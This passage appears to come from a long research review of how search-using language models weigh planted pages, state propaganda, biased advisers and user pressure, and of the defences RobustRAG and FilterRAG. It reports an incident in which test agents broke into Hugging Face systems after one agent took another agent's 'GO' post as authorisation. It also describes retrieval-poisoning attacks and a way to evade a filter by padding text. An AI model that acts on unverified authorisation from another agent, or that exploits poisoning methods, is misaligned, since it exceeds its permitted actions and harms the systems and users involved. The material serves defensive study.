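These figures depend on the comment staying online, and a moderator might delete it. They also come from open agents. The researchers couldn't test the commercial ones from OpenAI and Google without planting text on the real web. They did find that 12.1% of the citations in Gemini's reports went to user-written pages. After an early version of the paper became public, several online communities said they had been targets of such posts, and a forum on medical supplements changed its moderation.

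Removing all user-written pages blocked the attack but made the reports worse. That makes sense for restaurants, since people who have eaten there are a good source.

### When only one side reports a claim

The invented topics were harmless by design, so they don't show what happens when a government has an interest in the answer. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested this in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), using Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, both with web search. GDI built its questions from topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets had covered little or not at all. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims.

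Claude repeated the claim in 70% of these answers and Mistral in 71%. Of the answers that repeated it, Claude presented the claim as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, while Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% and Mistral in 20%. Multiplying these through gives the share of all 128 answers of each type:

| Treatment of the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat it | 30% | 29% |
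| Repeated it, with a warning or rebuttal | 42% | 14% |
| Repeated it, without endorsing or questioning it | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. GDI says that it had not and that only Russian state-aligned sites claimed otherwise. One Mistral answer stated that Russia had taken control as of August 2026, and named the Russian Ministry of Defence as its source without any caveat. Claude's answer also attributed the claim to the ministry, but it included the two facts that matter in a void, that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it couldn't find independent confirmation.

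GDI asked Mistral this question eight times, and the answers ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating the capture as settled fact. If GDI repeated the other questions as often, the 128 answers cover only 16 questions, and the difference between the models is less certain than it would be with 128 separate questions. The 70% figure also comes from questions that GDI chose because they were voids, and users presumably ask such questions much less often.

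Some of the claims were contested rather than known to be false. Russia does capture villages, and its ministry's announcement may be the first report of a real capture. Repeating such a claim and naming the source is not a failure, as GDI accepts. The 20% and 34% in the last row are the better measure of failure, since an unconfirmed statement from a party to the war doesn't justify presenting the claim as fact.

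In GDI's test, Claude and Mistral repeated propaganda claims equally often, although Claude read more sources per answer, including TASS, RT and Sputnik, which GDI never saw Mistral read. Reading more propaganda therefore did not lead to worse answers in this test. The ability to reject common propaganda narratives doesn't seem to stop a model from repeating propaganda either. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models* reports that the Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models without web search, and that Claude models did best at rejecting Russian narratives while Mistral's were in the bottom third. A model can learn to recognise familiar narratives during training, but its training can't cover very recent events, such as who held an obscure village last month.

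GDI also tried a remedy on Claude, a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. The list reduced the number of matched answers whose search results included those sites from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim was about the same, at 10 of 34 with the list and 13 of 34 without it. GDI notes that this is too few answers to show a difference. If the two sets are treated as independent, the gap of 9 percentage points has a margin of error of about 22 points, so the list could have helped somewhat, done nothing or made the answers worse.

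An exclusion list might do little here because it removes particular publishers, while the reports on Volnoye all depended on one statement that anyone could copy. If a site outside the list repeats the ministry's announcement, the model gets the same claim from a source that looks more neutral.

### How much the Pravda network explains

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 150 sites in the network, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). NewsGuard thinks the network targets chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

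The Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein* reports that in a 2025 audit, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims more than 33% of the time, and seven of them cited Pravda articles directly.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found that chatbots occasionally cited Kremlin-linked sites, mostly on questions with little coverage elsewhere. They concluded that gaps in reliable information could explain this without any manipulation. Their analysis was small, but they described their method in detail and gave each model the same prompt four times, on four computers in Manchester and Bern. Ridl, an analysis site on Russia, suspects that differences in method explain most of the discrepancy with NewsGuard's results, because NewsGuard has not fully disclosed its method.

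Both sides see a role for data voids. NewsGuard's co-chief executive Gordon Crovitz had already blamed them in October 2024, in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, and his colleague McKenzie Sadeghi wrote about propaganda that exploits them in *AI and Data Voids* in June 2025. The two sides still disagree about whether the network's flood of articles changes chatbots' answers, or whether chatbots would have found the same claims without it.

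NewsGuard's 33% doesn't show how often chatbots draw on the network's own pages, because the network copies its stories and a chatbot that repeats one may have read it on the site of RT or another original publisher. Direct citations are better evidence, and they seem to be rare. In an investigation by the German broadcaster NDR, chatbots cited the network in only two of 30 questions, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*. With so few questions, the true rate could be from about 1% to 22%.

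A much larger study, published by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in November 2026, had a similar result. It analyzed 31,739 answers from four AI search systems to questions about elections in Latvia and Sweden. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* reports that only 44 of the 4,531 citations to sources linked to hostile states, or about 1%, went to the Pravda network. The systems much more often cited the Russian Foreign Ministry, Sputnik, and Russian-language sites that had existed for years.

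Answers were much more likely to cite at least one such source when the question was in Russian. For Latvia, the share was 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4% in Latvian. For Sweden, it was 20.9% in Russian and at most 0.6% in the other languages. Wording also affected the share, which was 80% when the question asked about discrimination against Russian speakers in Latvia and 56.7% when it asked neutrally about minority-language rights. The study didn't show that these answers contained false claims, and citing the Foreign Ministry is reasonable in an answer about its position.

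Counting citations can miss some of the network's influence. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched in a way that produced no citations. The network's material can also reach chatbots through other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found the network's pages among Wikipedia's sources, and a chatbot that relies on a Wikipedia article based on those pages would cite Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found network content in Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use to train models. Excluding a site from searches would not remove what a model had already learned from it.

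Even so, the network's 3.6 million articles probably matter less than one might expect from their number, since a search keeps only a few results. Publishing more probably helps the network mainly on questions for which it would otherwise have no page.

In July 2026, the British think tank Demos reported on another Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the EU and the US have sanctioned. Demos asked five models about 50 of the foundation's narratives in English, French and German. According to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, 16.6% of answers used the foundation's material in ways that could help spread the propaganda, for instance by repeating it uncritically. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without saying that the information came from a sanctioned source, and 52% rejected or refuted the claims.

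OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 Mini, the OpenAI model Demos tested, was no longer in use and had been available only to developers, never in ChatGPT. This limits what the test shows about ChatGPT, but it doesn't affect the findings on the other four models.

None of these studies measures how many people see such answers. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda* estimates that chatbot users in the EU receive at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine each month. For each country, the project estimated how many people use chatbots for news, what share of their interest goes to Ukraine, and how many questions they ask per visit on average. It then assumed that 18% of the answers were Russian-influenced.

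The 18% comes from a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which Maristany de las Casas (2025) describes in *Talking points*. It is the share of answers that referred to Russian state or pro-Kremlin media, whether or not the answers repeated anything false. Some of the questions were deliberately manipulative, and according to Odessa Journal the rate was about 25% for those and just over 10% for neutral questions. If most people ask neutral questions, the same calculation gives under 300,000 answers a month.

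The estimate of interest in Ukraine is also fragile because it comes from Google Trends, which compares topics with one another, so the share depends on which topics the project included. Other assumptions lower the figure. For example, the project counts only one visit a month per person, so it regards its estimate as a conservative baseline.

Web traffic gives a firmer lower limit, but only on how many people follow links from chatbots to such sites. 24tv.ua's *Самые популярные чат-боты пиарят сайты с российской пропагандой* reports an analysis that counted at least 300,000 visits from chatbots to sanctioned pro-Kremlin sites between October and December 2025. ChatGPT sent more than 88,000 visitors to RT, a tiny part of an audience that runs to hundreds of millions of views. The count leaves out everyone who read a chatbot's answer without following a link.

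## Whether language models allow for motive and selection

Mistral Large repeated the Russian Ministry of Defence's claim about Volnoye as fact, without allowing for the ministry's interest in the war. Allowing for a source's interests is part of epistemic vigilance. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) takes the term from Dan Sperber and colleagues, who described it in 2010 as the capacity to evaluate both the source of a message and its content. A vigilant listener still accepts claims that survive scrutiny, so vigilance differs from distrust. It brought the simulated listeners of Fang and colleagues closer to the truth.

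A reader evaluating a source has to judge both its competence (does the speaker know the answer?) and its motive (would he say the same thing if the answer were different?). The seller who always supports A may know the answer, so a reader can discover that he is unreliable only by judging his motive. A track record reflects both competence and motive, but only on the subjects it covers. A ministry that reports the weather accurately may still have a reason to mislead people about a war.

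### A rational listener

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compare language models with a model of advice-taking by Kerem Oktar and colleagues. The speaker in this model cares partly about the listener and partly about himself:

$$R_{\text{joint}}(a) = \lambda R_L(a) + (1-\lambda) R_S(a)$$

Here a is the action the listener takes after the advice, R_L(a) is what she gains from that action, and R_S(a) is what the speaker gains from it. The speaker's benevolence λ ranges from 0, if he cares only about himself, to 1, if he cares only about her.

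The speaker predicts how a listener who takes him literally would respond to each thing he could say, and he tends to say whatever leads to the highest joint reward. The probability of a statement is proportional to the exponential of β times its expected joint reward, so a higher β means that he picks the best statement more consistently. To infer the product's value from his recommendation, the vigilant listener multiplies her prior for each possible value by the probability that this speaker would recommend the product if it had that value. If she doesn't know his benevolence or incentives, she averages over the possibilities.

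For example, suppose a product is worth either 1 or −1 to the buyer. The speaker can recommend it, in which case a trusting buyer would buy it, or say nothing, in which case nobody gains or loses. With β = 2, his recommendation has these likelihood ratios in favour of the product being good:

| Speaker | No commission | Commission of 1 | Commission of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend (λ = 0.9) | 6.0 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
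| Stranger (λ = 0.2) | 1.5 | 1.15 | 1.00 |

A stranger with a commission of 1 recommends a good product with probability 0.88 and a bad one with probability 0.77, so his recommendation is weak evidence that the product is good. Recommendations from five such strangers who choose independently only double the odds that it is good, while recommendations from five friends with the same commission multiply them by about 4,000. The calculation assumes that the speaker knows what the product is worth, so it covers motive but not competence.

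### Advisers with known motives

Wu and colleagues first tested whether models treat advice differently from information that nobody meant to share. Two players estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones an image contained. Player 1 had easy images, and Player 2 had hard ones with the same answers. After guessing, Player 2 saw a number from Player 1 and could revise the guess. The number was either advice or Player 1's own answer, which Player 2 had "spied" on.

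GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved further towards the spied answers than towards the advice, as people do, and further when the players shared rewards than when they competed. Asking the models to reason before answering made them more credulous, and in three of four cases they moved more than 60% of the way to Player 1's number, compared with 34% to 37% for people.

In the second test, a stranger, neighbour, friend or lover recommended an option in finance, property or medicine, and stood to gain one of four amounts, from nothing to $1,000. Ten language models rated the option after each of the 16 recommendations. In separate conversations, they rated how much they trusted each speaker and how attractive each incentive was. The researchers put the trust and incentive ratings into the rational model and correlated its predictions with the language models' ratings of the options. The table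 gives results for the seven larger language models.

| Model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people's judgements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

The last three, which are reasoning models, did worse. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when it received the advice itself, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it. Three smaller models scored between 0.29 and 0.61.

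A high correlation shows that a model ranks speakers sensibly, but not that it trusts them the right amount. A model that believed every speaker too much by the same margin would have the same correlation. The models also judged all 16 speakers in one conversation in which only the speaker and the incentive changed, which made the inference easy.

### Sponsored videos

Wu and colleagues then used 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube, with brand names removed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B rated the product, how much the deal benefited the channel, and how much viewers could trust the channel. Each rating came from a separate conversation. Across twelve combinations of model and prompt, the ratings' correlation with the rational model ranged from −0.01 to 0.19.

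The drop is large, but some of it may come from the material. Every speaker in this test was a paid sponsor, so the incentives probably varied less than when they ranged from nothing to $1,000, and a narrower range usually lowers a correlation. Wu and colleagues note that the ratings may also reflect whether a channel seems knowledgeable, which the rational model ignores. The models could therefore be discounting sponsored claims as a group without the correlation showing it.

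Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skepticism*, report a way to prevent the drop. They moved the three tests to language teaching, with tutors who have different incentives, and prompted models to reason step by step about what the tutor was trying to achieve. They report correlations with the rational model of 0.94 in the structured test and 0.29 to 0.35 on real teaching material.

However, this study can't count as independent support. Its figures for the ten comparison models match those of Wu and colleagues to three decimal places, although the task was supposedly different. Separate measurements would almost never agree this closely, so the study appears to have copied its comparison figures from the earlier paper. It therefore doesn't show that the new prompt beats an ordinary one on the same task.

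### Advice during a task

An agent that acts on bad advice can do more damage than one that overrates a product. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a security test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm. Another agent then wrote "GO" on a shared message board, where anyone with access could have posted it, and the first agent took this as authorisation and ran the code.

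In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Robinson and colleagues tested Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8 on three tasks. The agents had to find a safe download among websites that carried viruses, pick the best of four online listings while avoiding a scam, or choose the one code change in four that fixed a security flaw. A second model, GPT-5, had the right answer and sent the agent suggestions, trying to help in one condition and to mislead in the other.

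Without an adviser, the models succeeded about 71% of the time. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and hostile advice cut it to about 31%. Hostile advice lowered success most on web tasks (by 50 points) and least on code tasks (by 26 points). Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on web tasks but only 10 on code tasks. The figures for individual models are rough because there were only four web tasks.

Robinson and colleagues conclude that skill at a task is largely separate from vigilance, because success without advice didn't significantly predict success under hostile advice. But a correlation of 0.28 over only 18 model-task pairs is compatible with anything from a slight negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one.

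Following the adviser was also somewhat reasonable, because the system prompt mentioned the external adviser without warning that it might be hostile. An agent could fairly assume that whoever set up the task had chosen the adviser to be useful. The agent could still have checked each suggestion, which is the other half of Sperber's definition.

### Claims that nobody can check

In an early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) found that signs of credibility had little effect on models. They collected disputed questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and real web pages that gave conflicting answers. A page's relevance to the question was a much better predictor than its style of whether a model would adopt its answer. Adding one sentence at the top saying the text was about the question made models adopt a page's answer substantially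 more often. References and a confident tone had a neutral or negative effect.

The models were not necessarily wrong to ignore references, which are as easy to invent as endorsements. But a page's relevance to the question had already helped it get retrieved, so someone who copies the question into a planted page can benefit twice, first at retrieval and again when the model weighs the page.

Later tests found that models do respond to signs of credibility. The 13 models in *Whose Facts Win?* ranked sources consistently. *One Shot Dominance* found that invented endorsements made planted documents much more persuasive, and Basta and colleagues found a similar effect for citations in conversation. The three set-ups differ from Wan and colleagues' in too many ways to show why the results changed.

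Basta and colleagues selected questions that a model answered the same way every time, some correctly and some incorrectly. A simulated user then pushed for the wrong answer when the model had been right and the right answer when it had been wrong. The user simply disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the demand or cited a textbook. The seven models were GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and three sizes of Ministral 3. The main test used about 23,000 conversations.

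The researchers used separate measures for how well a model distinguishes users who are right from users who are wrong and how readily it gives way in general. The first measure, d′, is the difference between the rates at which the model gives way to each group, after converting each rate to a z-score. A model that gives way to 90% of users who are right and 80% of those who are wrong has a d′ of 0.44. One that gives way to 50% and 5% has a d′ of 1.64, although it corrects fewer of its own mistakes.

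The GPT-6 models had a d′ of 1.5 to 1.8 and gave way to a mistaken user in at most 25% of conversations. Llama gave way in 96–100% of conversations, whether the user was right or wrong. The Ministral models and DeepSeek had a d′ below 0.9, and all three Ministral sizes gave way to a mistaken user more than half the time.

Giving way readily when a user disagrees is more defensible for a weak model. Among the questions it answered consistently, the smallest Ministral got 631 wrong and 555 right, so a user who disagreed with it would often have been right to disagree. DeepSeek got only 145 wrong and 1,053 right, yet it gave way to mistaken users in 55% to 97% of conversations, depending on the kind of pressure.

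Five of the seven models gave way more readily when the user cited a textbook than when the user simply disagreed. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real ones could have used them to tell the two cases apart. DeepSeek and the three Ministral models instead got worse at this, with a lower d′.

More forceful wording generally had little further effect, but it made the two GPT-6 models less likely to give way. Repeating a demand or raising one's voice takes no effort, so a rational listener would ignore both. The GPT-6 models seem to have gone further and counted insistence against the user.

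The same models were much harder to push into breaking a rule. In a second test, they handled customer accounts and were allowed to change an email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven, including Llama and DeepSeek, never changed an address without that confirmation. The prompt in this test specified which evidence counted and where to find it, whereas in the first test the models had to decide that for themselves.

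### Informative reports that models throw away

A model can also be too sceptical, and for a bad reason. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, used a game with two urns, one with mostly red chips and one with mostly blue. The model sees a chip from one urn, then hears another participant report the colour of a second chip from the same urn. It has to state how reliable the reporter is and then estimate which urn the chips came from.

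The reports were true 80% of the time, though the models weren't told this. If one urn contains 80% red chips and the other 20%, a directly observed chip has a likelihood ratio of 4, and a report with a reliability of 0.8 has a ratio of 2.1. If the model sets the reliability at exactly 0.5, the ratio is 1 and the report has no effect. Arnold and colleagues call setting it at 0.5 declining to assess the reporter.

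They varied only the description of the reporter. The table covers six of their ten configurations, with 150 sessions for each group. The same model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two configurations.

| Configuration | Declined, Black reporter | Declined, white reporter | Reliability when assessed, Black | Reliability when assessed, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | 46% | 9% | 0.85 | 0.81 |
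| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 34% | 13% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low effort | 35% | 47% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Luna at high effort trusted Black reporters slightly more than white ones in the cases it assessed, so an audit limited to those cases would have found no bias against Black reporters. With the cases it declined to assess included, its average reliability was 0.69 for Black reporters and 0.78 for white ones. Arnold and colleagues think this comes from training models not to use protected attributes. The model could ignore the reporter's race and still use the report, but it disregards both.

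The racial gap varied across models. Opus never declined, Terra declined white reporters more often, and the differences for Haiku and Sonnet weren't significant. Irrelevant details such as being left-handed also raised the rate of declining. An answer of 0.5 can be justified for a stranger with no track record, because it is the average for someone who considers every level of reliability equally likely. But giving that answer more often when the prompt says that the stranger is Black can't be justified.

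### Whether a reminder helps

If models can infer a speaker's motives but don't use this ability unprompted, a reminder should make them discount sources with a stake in the matter without reducing their trust in good ones. All four main studies tested something similar.

For the sponsored videos, Wu and colleagues added a sentence asking the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product. The correlation with the rational model rose in all twelve combinations, significantly in eight, to between 0.03 and 0.31. It was mostly higher for short transcripts than for long ones, which suggests that extra material distracts the models. These results favour the view that the models could make the inference but did not use it without a reminder, though even the best reminded model scored far below its result in the simple test.

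Robinson and colleagues asked their agents to rate the adviser's proposed action from −1 to 1. The average rating was −0.47 for hostile advice and 0.54 for helpful advice, so the models could often tell bad suggestions from good ones when asked. The researchers attribute the failures to naive trust, possibly a result of training that rewards models for satisfying users. But the ratings concern the content of the advice, and a model can recognise a bad plan without thinking about why someone proposed it.

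They then tried two remedies. One was a warning that the advice might be manipulative. The other was a program that uses the model's ratings to update an estimate of the adviser's trustworthiness, and weighs the suggestion against what the model would have chosen alone. The table combines their reported averages.

| | Hostile adviser | Helpful adviser | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 31% | 91% | 61% |
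| Warning | 49% | 76% | 62% |
| Program | 67% | 74% | 70% |

The warning barely helps when hostile and helpful advisers are equally common, because the models reject more good advice as well. The program does better, but the models scored 71% with no adviser. The program sides with the adviser only when trust in the adviser exceeds the model's own success rate. Trust starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.5 + v²/4 after one suggestion with a positive rating v, so for a model with a success rate of 0.71, the program would side with the adviser only if the rating were above 0.92. It therefore mostly ignores the adviser in the two tasks with a single decision.

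Instructions also reduced trust generally in the other two studies. Basta and colleagues told three models to change an answer only for a reason that survived a second check. When users claimed expertise, the instruction reduced how often Llama gave way to mistaken users from 97% of conversations to 11%, but it also reduced how often Llama accepted valid corrections from 99% to 38%. The instruction improved d′ only for Llama, and some of that gain may only reflect that Llama had given way to nearly everyone without it.

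When Arnold and colleagues warned Luna, running at low effort, that reports were not always accurate, it declined Black reporters in 72% of sessions, up from 34%, and white reporters in 37%, up from 13%. Telling the model to treat the description as irrelevant made it decline every group in 63–93% of sessions. The gap between Black and white reporters nearly disappeared only when the game ran for twelve rounds, with a score for each stated reliability and the true colour revealed after each round.

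These results don't settle whether models lack the ability or merely fail to use it, partly because the tests differed in how much relevant information a reminded model had. The YouTube transcripts showed that the speaker was a paid sponsor. The users in the conversation test offered only claims they could make whether or not they were true, so a reminded model could only check the question again, within the limits of its knowledge. Arnold and colleagues' prompts contained no evidence about the reporter's honesty. Failure to use an existing ability therefore explains part of the poor performance in the sponsorship test, where models had relevant evidence to use when reminded. The rest could be due to a lack of ability, the length of the transcripts or the measure itself.

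The studies provide even less evidence about selection. Their speakers make recommendations, give advice, press a point or report a colour, but none of them picks some true facts and leaves out the others. A model could pass every test in this section and still read a company's five favourable trial results without taking into account how many trials the company ran.

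## Weighing and ranking rules that allow for selection

If a language model doesn't account for how many trials a company ran, the user can ask, or a designer can build a rule that partly corrects for the omission. The table collects the results of the earlier calculations, which all started from five passages that support A, from sources with a reliability of 0.8. The last column gives the odds when four passages support A and one opposes it.

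| How the passages reached the reader | Odds on A after five for | Odds on A after four for, one against |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with independent errors | 1024 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| The retriever is 4 times as likely to show a page for A | 24 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| The retriever is 10 times as likely to show a page for A | 4.8 to 1 | 1 to 3.4 |
| Each later passage has an even chance of copying the first | 20 to 1 | 3.4 to 1, if the opposing passage came last |
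| Half of all pages come from sellers who always support A | 7.6 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| There is a 1% chance that one party planted all five | 32 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| One author ran 20 tests and fills five places, favourable results first | 2.7 to 1 | 1 to 17 million |
| Only people who want readers to believe A write about it | 1 to 1 | does not arise |

The last column varies far more than the middle one. An author who puts favourable results first shows an unfavourable one only when he has run out of favourable ones, so four favourable results and one unfavourable one mean that the other 15 tests also went against A. But the same mixture removes the suspicion that one party planted all the passages. So a reader can't tell how much weight to give a dissenting passage until she has some idea of how it got there.

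### A procedure for the reader

The corrections amount to four steps.

1. Ask how likely these passages would be to appear if A were false. Most of the corrections work by raising this probability. A query worded in A's terms, or an author who gains if readers believe A, makes support for A likely either way.
2. Merge passages that share an origin. Reprints, rewrites and articles based on one press release count as one passage, or slightly more if their authors checked something for themselves.
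3. Allow for planting. Even a small chance that one party wrote everything on the screen limits what agreement can prove.
4. Consider what is missing. If someone would probably have reported A had it been true, and the search would have found the report, its absence lowers the odds.

Suppose five passages support A, and two of them reprint the story in a third. Merging the reprints with their source leaves three origins and odds of 64 to 1 for A. If the query's wording made pages for A four times as likely to appear, each origin has a likelihood ratio of 1.88, and the odds fall to 6.7 to 1. Allowing for a 1% chance of planting lowers them to 6.2 to 1. Finally, suppose a regulator would have published a notice 70% of the time if A were true and never otherwise, and its website has none. The missing notice multiplies the odds by 0.3, which leaves 1.9 to 1.

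The possibility of planting has little effect here, although on its own it cut 1024 to 32. Even without planting, three pages from a one-sided retriever would all support a false claim one time in eight, and the extra 1% from planting adds little to that.

For the same reason, the reader shouldn't multiply the discounts in the table. A retriever that favours A four to one reduces the odds by a factor of 43, and a 1% chance of planting reduces them by a factor of 32. Dividing 1024 by both factors would give odds below even, as if five passages for A were evidence against it. Accounting for both effects in a single calculation gives odds of 18 to 1.

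The reader seldom knows these numbers exactly, but she can still use the procedure to find which correction matters most, and so what to check. In the example, accounting for the regulator's website changed the odds more than accounting for possible planting did.

### Answering from one passage at a time

Several systems automate part of step 3. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which keeps a planted passage from influencing how the model reads the others. The model answers the question separately from each retrieved passage or small group of passages, and says "I don't know" if the text doesn't help. The system then combines the answers.

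One way to combine the answers is to count how many contain each keyword. The system keeps the keywords that appear in at least a fifth of the answers, and the model writes the final answer from these without seeing the passages again. If ten passages each give an answer and one passage is planted, the system drops a false name that appears only in the planted passage's answer. If only five passages give an answer, one answer is already a fifth, so the system keeps the false name.

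The other way works as the model writes each word. The system has the model read each passage alone, then adds up the probabilities it gives each candidate word. A probability can't exceed 1, so one planted passage can add at most 1 to any word's total. If a word leads by more than 1 in the total from the honest passages, a single planted passage can't put another word ahead of it.

Limits like these make a guarantee possible. For each question, Xiang and colleagues work out every set of words that could survive if an attacker added one passage, with any content and in any position. They have the model answer from each set and certify the question only if all the answers are right. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the whole system and designs the passage to defeat it, which testing against known attacks can't establish.

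The tests used 100 questions from each of several sets, with ten Google results per question. With the small open model Mistral 7B and word counting, RobustRAG correctly answered 71% of the questions from RealtimeQA, a set about recent news, when there was no attack. The ordinary system answered 69%, so the defence did not reduce accuracy here. The certified share was 38%. On Natural Questions, RobustRAG answered 61% correctly, and the certified share was 26%. Under two existing attacks, PoisonedRAG and one that hides instructions in a passage, RobustRAG gave the attacker's answer at most 15% of the time in any test, while attacks on the undefended system could succeed more than 90% of the time.

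The 38% is a lower limit. RobustRAG answered another 33% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly without an attack, but those answers had no guarantee, and an attacker who adapts might change anywhere from none to all of them. The models are old and small, and 100 questions leave a margin of error of about ten points either way.

Xiang and colleagues assume that useful honest passages outnumber planted ones, and mostly test one planted passage in ten. They argue that an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results of a trusted search engine, which seems reasonable for a question that many people have written about. But the five texts in the original PoisonedRAG attack filled 96% of the retrieved places on Natural Questions, and in a data void an interested party may have written every page. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented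 Generation*, also object that an attacker who adds enough texts can still succeed.

Counting answers also treats passages as independent. Five reprints of one mistaken story get five votes, so a system that counts answers should merge copies first. Having the model read each passage separately, as RobustRAG does, helps against a single planted text that calls the right answer out of date, because that text works by discrediting the passages read alongside it.

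### Filtering suspicious passages

A filter removes planted texts before the main model reads anything, so it could work even when they outnumber the honest ones, if it can detect them. Edemacu and colleagues built such a filter, FilterRAG. A small language model answers the question from each retrieved text. The filter counts how often words similar to those in the question or that answer occur in the text, and divides by the number of different words in the text. A text with 50 different words and 15 such occurrences scores 0.3. The filter discards any text that scores 0.2 or more, because a PoisonedRAG text has to resemble the question and support one answer in few words.

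For each question, the researchers retrieved two planted texts and two honest ones, filtered them, and kept up to two. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy, followed by the share of questions to which it gave the attacker's answer.

| Question set | Nothing planted, no filter | Planted texts, no filter | Planted texts, FilterRAG | Texts tuned to the retriever, FilterRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 90.8%, 9.0% | 0.0%, 90.0% | 87.0%, 9.0% | 73.3%, 9.0% |
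| MS-MARCO | 85.1%, 5.0% | 17.3%, 82.4% | 84.0%, 9.0% | 72.9%, 11.0% |
| Natural Questions | 83.3%, 2.0% | 11.9%, 87.0% | 81.8%, 3.0% | 81.6%, 5.0% |

The filter nearly removed the attack's effect on which answer the model gave, but accuracy did not always recover. According to the paper's conclusion, the accuracy gap to an unattacked system is at most 0.2%, but its results include gaps of up to 19 percentage points. A second version, which trains a classifier on four measurements of each text, was usually somewhat more accurate.

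On MS-MARCO, lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 removed almost every planted text and cut the attacker's success from 9% to 5%, the same rate as with no planted texts. But accuracy fell from 84.0% to 62.4%, because the filter also removed honest texts. Raising the threshold to 0.3 instead let more planted texts through, and accuracy fell to 76.4%.

Edemacu and colleagues report no accuracy for the filter on a corpus without planted texts, which is what most users would have most of the time. They also didn't test an attacker who knows about the filter, since the one in the table's last column tuned his texts to the retriever, not to FilterRAG. Someone who knew the rule could presumably add a few dozen unrelated words to enlarge the denominator. An attacker who knew Kumar and Sahaym's own filter evaded it almost every time.

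The score is also close to a measure of how much a text echoes the question, the giveaway that Kumar and Sahaym warned about, so the filter may discard the honest page that answers most directly. Any such filter works only if false texts look different from true ones, and a careful liar has good reason to make them look the same. Blocking named publishers avoids this problem, but the exclusion list that GDI tried on Claude did not detectably reduce how often Claude agreed with the claims.

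### Searching for both sides

A reader who suspects that her query favoured A can run a second one that favours the opposite. Suppose "benefits of zinc for colds" makes pages for A four times as likely to appear, and "zinc does not help colds" makes pages against A four times as likely. If the first search returns five pages for A and the second returns five against, the two results cancel exactly. They would cancel at any strength of bias, as long as it was the same for both queries, so she doesn't need to know w.

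The second search becomes informative when it returns pages for A despite the query's wording, because each such page has a likelihood ratio of 8.5. If it returns three pages for A and two against, those five results alone favour A by about 170 to 1.

Searching for both wordings of a claim helps only if there are honest pages on both sides to find. Someone planting documents can write pages for both wordings, and in a data void the second search may return nothing relevant. In a very large index, each search may return only pages that support its own wording. The odds then correctly stay unchanged, but a model may wrongly report that experts are divided.

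It is harder to say how well this works in practice. Leung and Urminsky found that people changed their beliefs more after seeing broader results. But changing a belief doesn't necessarily make it more accurate, and nobody was attacking their search engine, so their result can't be compared directly with the accuracy and attack success rates of RobustRAG and FilterRAG. An agent could run the second query automatically, which might help GPT-5.6 Luna, whose searches tended to repeat the user's wrong guess. It would help less with models that found the contrary evidence and still gave the wrong answer.

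### The cost of too much suspicion

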